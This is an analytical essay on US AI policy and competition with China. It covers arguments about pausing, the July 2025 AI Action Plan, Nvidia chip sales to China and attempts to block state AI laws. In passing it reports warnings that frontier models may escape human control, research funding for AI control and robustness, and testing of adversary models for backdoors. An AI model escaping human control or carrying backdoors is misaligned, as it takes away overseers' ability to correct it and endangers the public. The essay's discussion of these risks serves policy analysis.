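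Raschka and Epoch AI compared models that anyone can download with models that companies keep to themselves. This is an indirect comparison of China and the US, and it works only because the best downloadable models are Chinese. A Chinese company might have a better model in private, but American companies certainly do, so the true lead is probably longer than three months. Benchmarks can also overstate the ability of a model whose developers have distilled a stronger one, because it may copy good answers to familiar kinds of question without matching the original on new ones.

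Even so, this premise holds up fairly well for a pause of six months or more that China ignored, but it fails for a one-month delay because every estimate in the table is longer than a month.

Vance told Beck that if the Chinese caught up, "we may never, ever have an edge" over them again. If he was right, even a small negative number in the table would be a disaster. Recent history is evidence against him, because Chinese laboratories caught up from much further behind, and there is no obvious reason American ones could not do the same. The case for a permanent lead depends on AI taking over AI research and widening the leader's advantage every month. That is possible, but such a leader would also have the most reason to fear losing control of what it was building.

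### Whether China would pause

The argument assumes that China would keep developing AI if the United States paused. Beijing has not had to make that choice, so the evidence is indirect and concerns what Chinese leaders want from AI and how dangerous they think it is.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has argued that Beijing mostly wants to spread AI through factories, services and government. He does not see China racing to superintelligence. In a conversation with Douthat, *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (Douthat), he discussed China's main weakness, a shortage of chips, and its advantages in energy and deployment. He also discussed how the Chinese view America's fixation on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental task a person can).

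Official plans support Chan's argument. The State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025, which set targets for adoption but no date for superintelligence. AI agents and smart devices were to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the plan. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said his goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, named artificial superintelligence as his company's ultimate aim. The Chinese military has its own programme. Mulvenon (2025), an intelligence specialist at Pamir Consulting, told a Senate subcommittee that December about the military's use of AI and its implications for export controls on chips. The army's stated goal is to move from "informatised" warfare, built on networks and data, to "intelligentised" warfare, built on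 AI. A government can want military AI without wanting superintelligence, but it would find it hard to give up the models that military AI depends on.

Chinese leaders have also talked more about safety. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, described how worries about catastrophic risk had spread from scientists into party documents. Less than a month before Vance spoke to Douthat, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. Xi's speeches carry weight because they give everyone below him "something to cite", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, which was discussing Sheehan's annotated edition of another Xi speech on AI.

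On 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's action plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai, and the government published its own plan for global AI governance. Much of that plan concerned access to AI for poorer countries, shared infrastructure and common standards. It also called for risk assessment and safety rules, but did not offer to slow AI development. An organisation based in Shanghai would have increased China's influence over those standards, so competition for diplomatic leadership explains the proposal at least as well as fear does.

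In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

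The essay weakens the view that China's leaders cannot see the danger and would therefore never stop, though it is not an offer. A government that took the essay seriously would have its own reasons to want a pause, but it might still prefer the Americans to pause first and alone. The evidence that China would refuse any pause is much weaker than the evidence that it would probably not follow an unconditional American one.

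### Which danger is worse

Even if a Chinese lead were certain, the objection to a pause would hold only if that lead were worse than what the pause is meant to prevent. Concern about a Chinese lead extends well beyond Trump's officials. Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defense for policy under Biden, said on a podcast with Chivvis that if China dominated AI worldwide, it would spread models "with CCP characteristics" (Chinese Communist Party), which would not suit the American way of life. The fear Vance described to Beck was military. He imagined a battlefield on which Americans carried muskets and the Chinese carried M-16s. He also imagined rockets that AI had made far more accurate.

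In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), which the Office of Senator Jim Banks reposted.

Such a ranking depends on assumptions about both probability and harm. Let p be the amount by which a pause lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe and D the harm from the catastrophe. Let q be the amount by which the pause raises the chance of a Chinese lead and C the harm from that lead. The pause is worth taking when pD is greater than qC. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a pause would cut the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 20. It would be worth taking only if the catastrophe were more than ten times as bad as the lead.

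People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone can easily accept that ratio. Someone who thinks p is close to zero, because six months of safety research would achieve little, will reject the pause however bad the catastrophe would be. By saying "enslaved", Vance makes C almost as large as D. The harms that he and Kahl described elsewhere, such as propaganda and better missiles, are serious but much less severe than enslavement.

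Vance's objection is also hard to apply to the case Douthat raised, in which AI was getting out of control. If American laboratories could not control their systems, Chinese laboratories that went on to build similar ones would probably have the same trouble. The result might be AI that nobody could control, even in Beijing. Vance's fear makes sense only if the Chinese could control what the Americans could not, or if the American alarm turned out to be false.

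Even if the danger is the technology itself, the assumption that most favours a pause, an American pause alone would be a weak remedy because China could still bring about the disaster. The pause would delay it by roughly the length of the American lead, plus any time China lost by having no one to follow. This is why the more careful advocates of a pause have rarely asked for the United States to stop alone.

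### Pausing together

The 2023 letter had asked for a joint pause. Nate Soares, one of the most pessimistic of the prominent campaigners, argued for a broader one in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a Carnegie podcast. He said the United States, China and other countries should join to stop the building of superintelligence. In a truly mutual pause r is zero, so the US lead, L − rT, stays at L however long the pause lasts. The answer to Vance's question is an ordinary bargain between rivals, in which the United States would stop on condition that China did too.

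The serious objection to a joint pause is that China might agree and then cheat. Each government would need a way to check that the other had stopped, and whichever side broke the deal would gain the most from a secret training run. This is a much better argument than assuming America would have to stop alone, but because it concerns verification, it gives Washington a reason to find out what checks China would accept.

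Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He thought that nations should keep their sovereignty over the technology and that bureaucratic management was the wrong way to reach a good future with it. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The administration would therefore accept international checks on biological weapons, carried out with AI, but refused to put AI itself under international control.

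Kratsios had reasons that a supporter of restraint could share. Many UN governments have no frontier laboratories and no experience testing frontier models, and China would have a large say in any body they set up. He did not rule out a direct agreement between Washington and Beijing, and the two governments did hold a dialogue on AI in 2026. But the administration argues against pausing because China would not join, and it makes that refusal more likely by turning down the forums where China says it wants to talk. Vance did not tell Douthat whether anyone had put his question to the Chinese.

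## The AI Action Plan, July 2025, and chip sales to China

In May, when Vance told Douthat that he did not know whether the government could pause AI, his colleagues were already writing the AI Action Plan, which could have settled the question. Trump had ordered the plan in January, and the White House published it on 23 July. Its 28 pages contain more than 90 recommendations, several of them about safety, but no condition under which the United States would slow down. The plan also aimed to keep advanced chips away from America's adversaries, so it is a good standard for judging the administration's later decisions on selling chips to China.

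### The letters from OpenAI and Anthropic

The Office of Science and Technology Policy invited ideas for the plan from 6 February to 15 March 2025. According to NITRD, the federal research office that helped run the consultation, officials wanted to know how to sustain American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. They received 10,068 relevant replies and published them in April. In the White House (2025) announcement, Kratsios said the number of replies reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI.

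Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan analysed the replies for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. About 755 came from companies, non-profits, academics and other organisations. More than 9,000 came from individuals, nearly all worried about AI companies infringing copyright. Some organisations shared the administration's wish to lead the world in AI, while others wanted more federal guardrails, and many asked for rules on high-risk uses.

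Chris Lehane, who ran global affairs at OpenAI, sent its reply on 13 March. He quoted Vance's Paris speech and made the argument that restraint helps China more fully than Vance had. OpenAI (2025) argued that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that DeepSeek had shown the American lead to be narrow and shrinking. State legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. State laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so OpenAI thought they would handicap only the American companies.

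Lehane proposed a voluntary partnership with the Commerce Department. Companies that joined would share what they knew about risks and could test models at secure federal sites. In return, they would be protected from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such rules was SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm that Newsom had vetoed in 2024. He acknowledged that only Congress could preempt state laws. TechTarget reported that Google also asked for federal rules to override state rules.

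OpenAI was right that California would struggle to fine a laboratory in Hangzhou that only puts its models online, but the same is true of every law that American companies obey and Chinese ones do not, including tax and employment law. Whether a particular law threatens the American lead depends on how much it slows a developer, and OpenAI gave no estimate of that. The figure of 781 doesn't measure it either, because it counts proposals on every kind of AI question, and most proposals never become law.

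Lehane used China again in his argument about copyright. He wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on everything and American ones lost "fair use", which allows some copying without permission. The New York Times and several authors were suing OpenAI over whether fair use covers such training. The argument may have some merit, since data affects how good a model is, but it has nothing to do with safety. It shows how easily a company can use the China objection against any cost it wants to avoid.

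Anthropic (2025) had replied a week earlier and also cited DeepSeek. Anthropic's testers had found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording was plainly malicious. They did not think R1 was capable enough to be dangerous, but they expected later models to be. Anthropic said its own latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was already getting worryingly better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. It therefore wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and build up the ability to test any powerful model, foreign or American. It also thought the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence of such risks appeared.

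Anthropic's other main request was for tighter export controls, which it said would "widen the U.S. AI lead". It asked the administration to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the American limits. Many other countries could then buy up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100s per order, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted this limit lowered because smugglers might pass the chips on to China.

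Both companies had something to gain. OpenAI would have escaped some state laws and copyright claims. Anthropic already ran the tests that it thought the government might have to require, and tighter controls would have hurt its Chinese competitors. But both wanted strict chip controls on China to continue, and OpenAI suggested extending them to chips that run models on a large scale and to components for making advanced chips.

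### The race and the red tape

Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, Trump's secretary of state and national security adviser, signed the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). They began, as the administration's AI website does, with the "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They wrote that whoever had the "largest AI ecosystem" would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and that America had to win this race just as it had won the space race.

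The comparison with the space race is weaker than it looks. The space race had a finish, because everyone could see who landed on the Moon first. A country with the largest AI ecosystem has to keep defending its lead, so nobody can say when the race is over and the winner can safely slow down. The space race rivals also accepted limits while they were competing. In January 1967, two and a half years before the first Moon landing, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit.

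The plan has three "pillars". The first is to speed up innovation, mostly by removing rules and getting government and industry to use more AI. The second is to build data centres, chip factories and power plants, with faster permits. The third covers diplomacy and security, and combines selling American AI to allies with keeping it from adversaries.

In its section on red tape, the AI Action Plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and it applies this to the states as well as to Washington. It tells the White House budget office to work with agencies that provide AI-related funding, so that they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where its rules might make the money less effective. It also asks the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfere with the commission's work, and orders a review of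 the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden.

The officials said they did not want to interfere with "prudent laws" that were not unduly restrictive. They did not define prudent or burdensome, so a state legislature could not tell in advance whether a testing rule would cost it money. Congress had declined to block state AI laws three weeks earlier, and IAPP's analysts thought the plan went as far toward blocking them as it could without legislation.

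The White House did not mention China in the introduction. In the body of the plan, the words "China" and "Chinese" appear five times:

- twice in a recommendation to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points;
- once in a comparison of the two countries' power grids;
- twice in a passage on international bodies, including its heading, which criticises Chinese companies' influence on standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

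None of these five mentions of China is in the section on regulation. The export control passages refer only to "adversaries" and "countries of concern". Readers still understood the policy to be about China. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, told Lawfare's readers the same day that it was about supremacy "in the race with China". The officials may have avoided the name because Trump was negotiating over trade with Beijing that summer. The plan only implies that safety rules would help China, and a reader has to combine the race in the introduction with the complaints about red tape to reach that claim.

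### Safety in the plan

Goldman's (2025) headline in Fortune, *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, also includes the claim that ethics and safety "get left behind". This is a fair description of the speeches around the plan but not of the plan itself, which includes more safety research and testing than the administration's rhetoric suggests.

The AI Action Plan acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It recommended that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, start a programme to study what happens inside models (interpretability), how to keep a system within limits even if it misbehaves (control), and how to make systems harder to fool with malicious inputs (robustness). Safety researchers had been asking for public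 money for all three.

The officials gave a military reason. A commander cannot rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict, so they argued that breakthroughs would let the United States use AI more fully in national security. The research would be equally useful to someone who mainly worries that AI might escape human control. But a government that funds it to use AI more widely has less reason to wait for the results before going ahead.

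The plan gives CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, the leading role in testing frontier models. CAISI would work with developers and other agencies to check for risks such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It would also test adversaries' systems for backdoors and compare their abilities with those of American systems. Agencies would seek to hire leading AI researchers for this work. The plan also proposes a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, as well as procedures for responding when AI systems fail.

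The AI Action Plan justified the tests on the grounds that American models were ahead, so dangers found in them were probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". This is a good reason to test, and it answers the objection that testing is at odds with the race. But this argument treats a dangerous American model mainly as a warning about future foreign ones. The American model could itself do the damage, and foreign laboratories might get the ability sooner by stealing or copying it.

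The strictest safety rule in the plan applied to biology laboratories. Researchers can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone with help from AI might order the pieces of a dangerous virus. The officials wanted every institution with federal research money to use suppliers that check both the sequences and the customers, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". AI developers faced no comparable requirement, and their part in the testing was voluntary.

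The table compares what the two companies had asked for with what the White House recommended.

| Issue | OpenAI | Anthropic | White House |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Preempt state rules on frontier model security for companies in a voluntary scheme | Not among its requests | Limit AI funding for states with burdensome rules |
| Tests of frontier models | Voluntary | Compulsory if evidence of critical risk appears | Voluntary |
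| Chips and China | Keep strict controls, perhaps extend them | Extend controls to the H20 | Enforce controls better and add new ones on parts of chip-making machines |

Anthropic's proposal tied further action to test results, but the AI Action Plan does not. It does not say what the government should do if CAISI finds that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and it sets no level of danger at which a company would have to delay a release, strengthen its safeguards or stop training. It also leaves loss of human control off its list of risks to test for, although Biden's order had included it.

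Some of this is easy to defend. The plan is advisory and has no legal force, as IAPP's analysts pointed out, and a president can act in an emergency without having published the conditions first. Thresholds for dangers that nobody has yet seen are also hard to write, but companies had managed to write some. At the time, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to hold back models if its safeguards were not good enough for their abilities. The officials could have recommended that CAISI work out a government equivalent, or at least ask whether one was feasible.

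The three executive orders that Trump signed with the plan bind federal agencies. They cover "woke AI" in government purchasing, permits for data centres, and exports of American AI. None of them puts the plan's safety recommendations into effect.

### Trump's speech on 23 July

Trump presented the plan at the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium in Washington. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025) lists Nvidia's Jensen Huang among the guests. The Hill and Valley Forum hosted the event with the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks regularly presents.

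According to Rev's transcript, *Trump AI Action Plan*, Trump said that America had started the AI race and would win it, because "we will not allow any foreign nation to beat us". He spoke warmly of Xi Jinping and said that the two countries were getting along very well. On copyright, he named China as the competitor and closely followed OpenAI's argument. He said American companies could not pay for every article their systems read, because "China's not doing it". He also asked for a single federal standard, so that the strictest state could not set the rules for everyone.

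The phrase people remember from the speech comes from a passage about exports. Biden had issued a "diffusion rule" in January 2025 that sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. In May, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would scrap the rule. Trump said the rule had driven friendly countries "into the arms of China". He promised to keep necessary security protections, but said the worst danger was to "forfeit the race" and leave America's partners with no choice but a rival's technology. *Trump Advances US Leadership in AI*, an editorial about exports from the government broadcaster VOA, also quoted the line.

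Trump was therefore warning that the United States might lose customers by refusing to sell. He was not talking about safety tests or a pause. Earlier in the speech, he did discuss danger, saying that AI brought "peril as well as" progress. He added that its power was not "a reason for retreat" but all the more reason for America to pioneer it "first and best". This was the closest he came to answering the question Douthat had put to Vance. His argument relies on whoever builds it first being able to control it, and he did not explain why they would be.

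Trump said that the United States was leading China "very, very substantially", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that modest restraint would lose the race. He said he wanted "smart" rules but gave no example of a safety rule he would accept. He claimed that Biden had regulated AI to confine it to a few large companies that the government could control, and said he thought Biden had "wanted to lose" the race.

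### Reactions

Industry was pleased with the plan. Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares* reported that a Meta executive applauded the strategy. Anthropic welcomed the faster permits and stronger safety testing, and noted that many of the recommendations matched its own. But it also wanted strict export controls and transparency standards for AI development, which it called crucial to keeping America's lead.

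The harshest critics mostly worried about present harms. More than 90 labour, environmental and consumer groups published a rival "People's AI Action Plan" and accused the administration of letting technology and oil companies write the rules. IAPP's analysts noted that the White House had left out guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails on high-risk uses, all of which organisations had often asked for.

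Some people who fear an AI catastrophe judged the plan more favourably. Zvi Mowshowitz, a prolific writer on AI who thinks the technology could well kill everyone, called his review *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* (2025). He disliked the talk of a race but thought most of the recommendations were sensible. That distinction is useful because the recommendations would have suited a cautious government, provided it also had a way to act on what its tests found.

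### Selling chips to China

In the plan's chapter on exports, the White House wrote that advanced computing power brings both economic and military strength, so "denying our foreign adversaries access to this resource" was a matter of national security. The administration's later decisions make that position awkward. Nine days before the plan's release, Nvidia had announced that the government would let it sell H20 chips to China again.

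| Date | Decision | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell H20s to China | Sales stop, and Nvidia takes a charge of $4.5 billion |
| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia says officials have assured it of licences | In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 | Approved customers only, with 25 per cent for the government; Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stay off limits |
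| 13 January 2026 | The Commerce Department issues a rule for chips of the H200's class | Case-by-case licences, testing in the United States, no military users, and a cap on China's volume at half of what American customers get |
| 19 November 2026 | A rule on remote access takes effect | Licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies |

The H20 scores about 2,400 on the Commerce Department's measure of "total processing performance", half of the 4,800 at which the 2023 limits begin. The measure is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. But the H20 has fast memory, which matters a great deal when a model is producing text. Anthropic had stressed this in March, because newer training methods have a model generate huge numbers of trial answers and learn from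 the good ones.

The H200 scores about 15,800, which is 6.6 times the H20's score and more than three times the 2023 limit. Trump said he had personally told Xi about the decision. The government collects its quarter of the price as a tariff when the chips, made in Taiwan, pass through the United States for testing. A direct charge on the exports would have been legally risky because the Constitution forbids export taxes.

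Officials could say that none of this contradicts the plan. Its recommendations on chips cover smuggling, allied cooperation and the parts of chip-making machines, and do not specify which chips China may buy. The H200 was also a generation behind Nvidia's best. But the plan recommends exporting American AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and China is not one of them. The H20 decision also looked like part of a trade bargain. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked it to a deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. The magnets are worth having, but a government that thought computing power would decide the future of the world would probably not trade it for them.

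### Dependence or computing power

Lutnick gave the other reason on television the day after Nvidia's announcement. He said the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Huang had been making a similar case for months. In May 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years, and he called the export controls a failure.

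Their argument is also about software. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching to another company's chips takes time and money. If Chinese developers cannot buy from Nvidia, they will have to switch, and their orders will pay for the Chinese technology company Huawei to improve its chips. Huawei could then sell to the rest of the world, and Washington would lose both the market and a means of pressure.

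China hawks replied that access to computing power would help China more than AI safety restraint would. On 28 July 2025, twenty former officials and security specialists, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick and called the H20 reversal a "strategic misstep". They thought the chips would speed up China's most advanced AI, including military AI. In January 2026, Amodei compared selling the H200 to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He had a commercial interest in weaker Chinese rivals, as Huang had in sales to China.

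The evidence from China favours the hawks on the main point. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. This supports Huang's claim that Chinese developers prefer American chips, but it also means that every chip Nvidia sells them eases their worst shortage.

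The effort to get China addicted to American technology has gone badly. Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark insulting, according to the Financial Times, and regulators told companies to avoid the H20. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the three months to October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the restriction began. China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before the controls, and it seems to want independence whether or not the United States is willing to sell. Because H20 sales were so low, allowing them probably did little harm. The H200 is a bigger risk because it is a much better chip and harder for Chinese companies to refuse.

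Chinese laboratories could use Nvidia's chips without importing them by renting time on them in data centres abroad. The rule of November 2026, described by the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026), was meant to close that route. The rule is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's reasoning, because renting is the kind of dependence that the US government controls best. An American official can cut off access to a rented chip in Malaysia, but not to one that a company in Shenzhen already owns.

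*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory behind the Kimi models, expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all remote access under the rule.

That estimate bears on Vance's fear about a pause. The lead that remains after a pause is L − rT, and chips affect r, the speed at which Chinese laboratories carry on. If losing access to chips cut r from 1 to 0.5, China would gain three months on the United States during a six-month American pause instead of six. Without a pause, the same cut would add three months to the American lead every six months. Release dates are only a rough measure of progress, and Moonshot is only one laboratory, but even a much smaller effect would outweigh a one-off delay of a few weeks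 for safety tests.

Export controls are therefore useful to people who want restraint, since a longer lead gives American developers more time to be careful. Amodei has held roughly this position since the Paris summit. The administration accepted the argument about China as a reason for fewer rules on American companies, but gave it much less weight as a reason to limit chip sales by one of them. The remote access rule, however, was a move towards tighter controls. In early December 2026 members of Congress wanted to put stricter chip controls into the annual defence bill, and according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026), they were waiting to hear whether Trump would agree.

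## The campaign to block state AI laws, 2025

The action plan's clause about limiting AI funds for states with burdensome rules was a fallback. Until 1 July 2025, three weeks before the plan came out, Republicans in Congress had been pushing for a ten-year ban on states enforcing almost any AI law. They argued, with the administration's support, that state laws would make the United States lose the AI race to China. No state had, or was close to passing, a law that would pause the training of a model, so they were using the China argument against ordinary regulation.

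### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

House Republicans put a 10-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. The House passed the package by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, 2025). Under the text quoted by the law firm Proskauer, states and localities could not enforce "any law or regulation" limiting, restricting "or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. A late change exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP.

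Congress often preempts state laws, but it usually replaces them with a federal rule, which this bill did not do. The bill also covered much software that few people would connect with a race against China. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that "automated decision systems" could include insurance algorithms and the models that set utility rates.

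Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to end debate. Each provision of a budget bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, which a ban on state laws alone does not. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. The government was already distributing $42.45 billion to the states under a programme called BEAD. Cruz added $500 million, and states that wanted it would have to accept a "temporary pause", still ten years long, on enforcing their AI laws.

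Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million, while Cantwell argued that it covered the whole programme. The government had promised each state a share, but no state had yet committed its money to the companies that would lay the cables. Cantwell said Cruz's text would bar a state from committing money to any project until it certified that it was complying with the pause, and would let federal officials take money back from states that refused. She gave the example of Utah, which had been counting on $317 million and had a law requiring businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI. On her reading, Utah would have had to stop enforcing that law or have its broadband money frozen.

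### "A massive gift to communist China"

Cruz made the China argument more bluntly than anyone in the administration. On 28 June he told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, that any Republican who voted to remove the ban was voting "to give a massive gift to communist China". He said the Chinese communists would dominate the world economy for a generation if America lost the race.

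His evidence was that the United States had regulated the early internet lightly in the 1990s, Europe had regulated it heavily, and American companies had beaten European ones. But China has controlled its internet far more tightly than Europe has, and it still produced Alibaba and Tencent. The comparison may explain why Europe fell behind, but it is a poor basis for predicting how well Chinese companies can compete.

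Other supporters also linked the ban to competition with China. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, wrote that it would keep Democratic states such as California and New York from "handing our future to Communist China", according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that a patchwork of state laws would have "serious implications" for America's race with China, TechCrunch reported. Lutnick and Sacks publicly supported the ban, and Lutnick argued that American companies should be able to build technology for the armed forces and critical industries "without interference from anti-innovation politicians".

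Opponents also used the China argument. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), Cantwell called Cruz's revised text "a massive giveaway to China" because it would also auction radio frequencies that the armed forces use. Cruz and Cantwell, the committee's two leaders, had accused each other of helping China within one month, for unrelated reasons.

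### Why Republicans voted it down

Seventeen Republican governors (2025) asked congressional leaders on 27 June to remove the ban. They called AI dominance "the next front in industrial competition" with "adversaries like Communist China", and mentioned that states had banned Chinese-linked companies from buying farmland. But they refused to give up their citizens' "health, safety, and prosperity" for that competition.

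The laws they were defending had little to do with frontier models. Arkansas had banned sexually explicit AI images of real people and protected residents from unauthorised use of their likeness. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects singers from AI copies of their voices. Cruz insisted that the ELVIS Act was safe because the ban on state AI laws did not cover laws of general application. Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, said he recognised the risk of competition from China but thought the ban's definitions were too broad to rely on. Cruz did not explain in his warning about China, nor Lutnick in his about the armed forces, how protecting singers' rights in Tennessee would hold back American laboratories.

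Many conservatives also distrusted the technology companies. The activist Mike Davis called the ban an "AI amnesty" on Steve Bannon's podcast and texted Trump to ask him to stay neutral, the Associated Press reported. Senator Josh Hawley promised on the same podcast to get the ban removed, and Senator Rand Paul said he would support an amendment to do it, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said everyone in the movement agreed on the need to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so".

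Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the Republican opposition in the Senate, agreed with Cruz to cut the ban to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and artists' voices. Critics said that even exempt laws would be blocked if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on the evening of 30 June and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, after four in the morning on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis, who opposed the wider bill, voted to keep it. Cruz voted to remove it, then named China among those who had "hated the moratorium" but did not mention the Republican governors who had opposed it.

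The vote count exaggerates the opposition, because the ban's supporters gave up once they knew they had lost. If united, the 47 Democrats needed only four Republicans to defeat the ban. Cruz had described the vote as a choice between America and communist China, but he still could not hold enough of his party's 53 senators to win.

Trump did not fight for the ban either. Cruz said the president had called the five-year compromise "a terrific agreement". After the ban was removed, the White House said Trump was "fully supportive" of the bill. He had good reason to put his tax cuts first, but he would probably have objected if he had believed state laws would make America lose the AI race.

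### The defence bill

The administration tried again to block state AI laws that autumn. Kratsios told senators in September that the administration did "not believe in allowing this patchwork to go forward", though Cruz did not say what a federal standard would contain, according to Roll Call (2025). After California passed SB 53 that month, Sacks complained on the *All-In* podcast that a "regulatory frenzy" in the states encouraged "woke AI" and would hurt start-ups, MeriTalk reported.

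On 18 November Trump wrote on his social network that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Without one, he said, China would "easily catch us in the AI race", NDTV reported. He asked Congress to pass the standard in the defence bill or in a separate bill. The defence bill seemed well suited to an argument about a foreign rival, because Congress passes one every year and its members take national security seriously.

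The attempt to block state AI laws through the defence bill failed. Cruz told Fox News that "it is the White House that is driving" the talks, while John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called the idea "controversial". On 2 December Steve Scalise, the second-ranking Republican in the House, said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Hawley called it "a terrible provision", Quartz reported. The negotiators published the bill on 7 December without it.

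Early the next morning, Trump announced that he would create "one rulebook" by executive order, according to StateScoop. The same day, he said Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China, sales that would help Chinese laboratories far more than a California law could.

### How the December order works

Trump signed the order on 11 December, with Cruz, Lutnick and Sacks beside him. "There's only going to be one winner here", he said, and it would probably be the United States or China. He said "we're winning by a lot", according to IANS's *Trump signs AI order to curb state rules*. He also said that Chinese companies had a single place to go for approvals, ClickOrlando (2025) reported. This is a fair argument for one set of rules instead of fifty, but not for having none. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services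 to the public. DeepSeek caught up with American companies under these rules, which are stricter than any American state has imposed.

A president cannot cancel state laws by order, as the Center for AI Safety's *Trump's preemption executive order* pointed out. Trump could only tell federal agencies to use the powers they already had. The White House published his instructions as Executive Order 14365:

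- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, including any that make models "alter their truthful outputs" or force companies to disclose information in breach of the Constitution.
- States on the list would lose BEAD money left over after building networks, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies would consider similar conditions on their grants, so that a state might have to promise not to enforce its law while it received the money.
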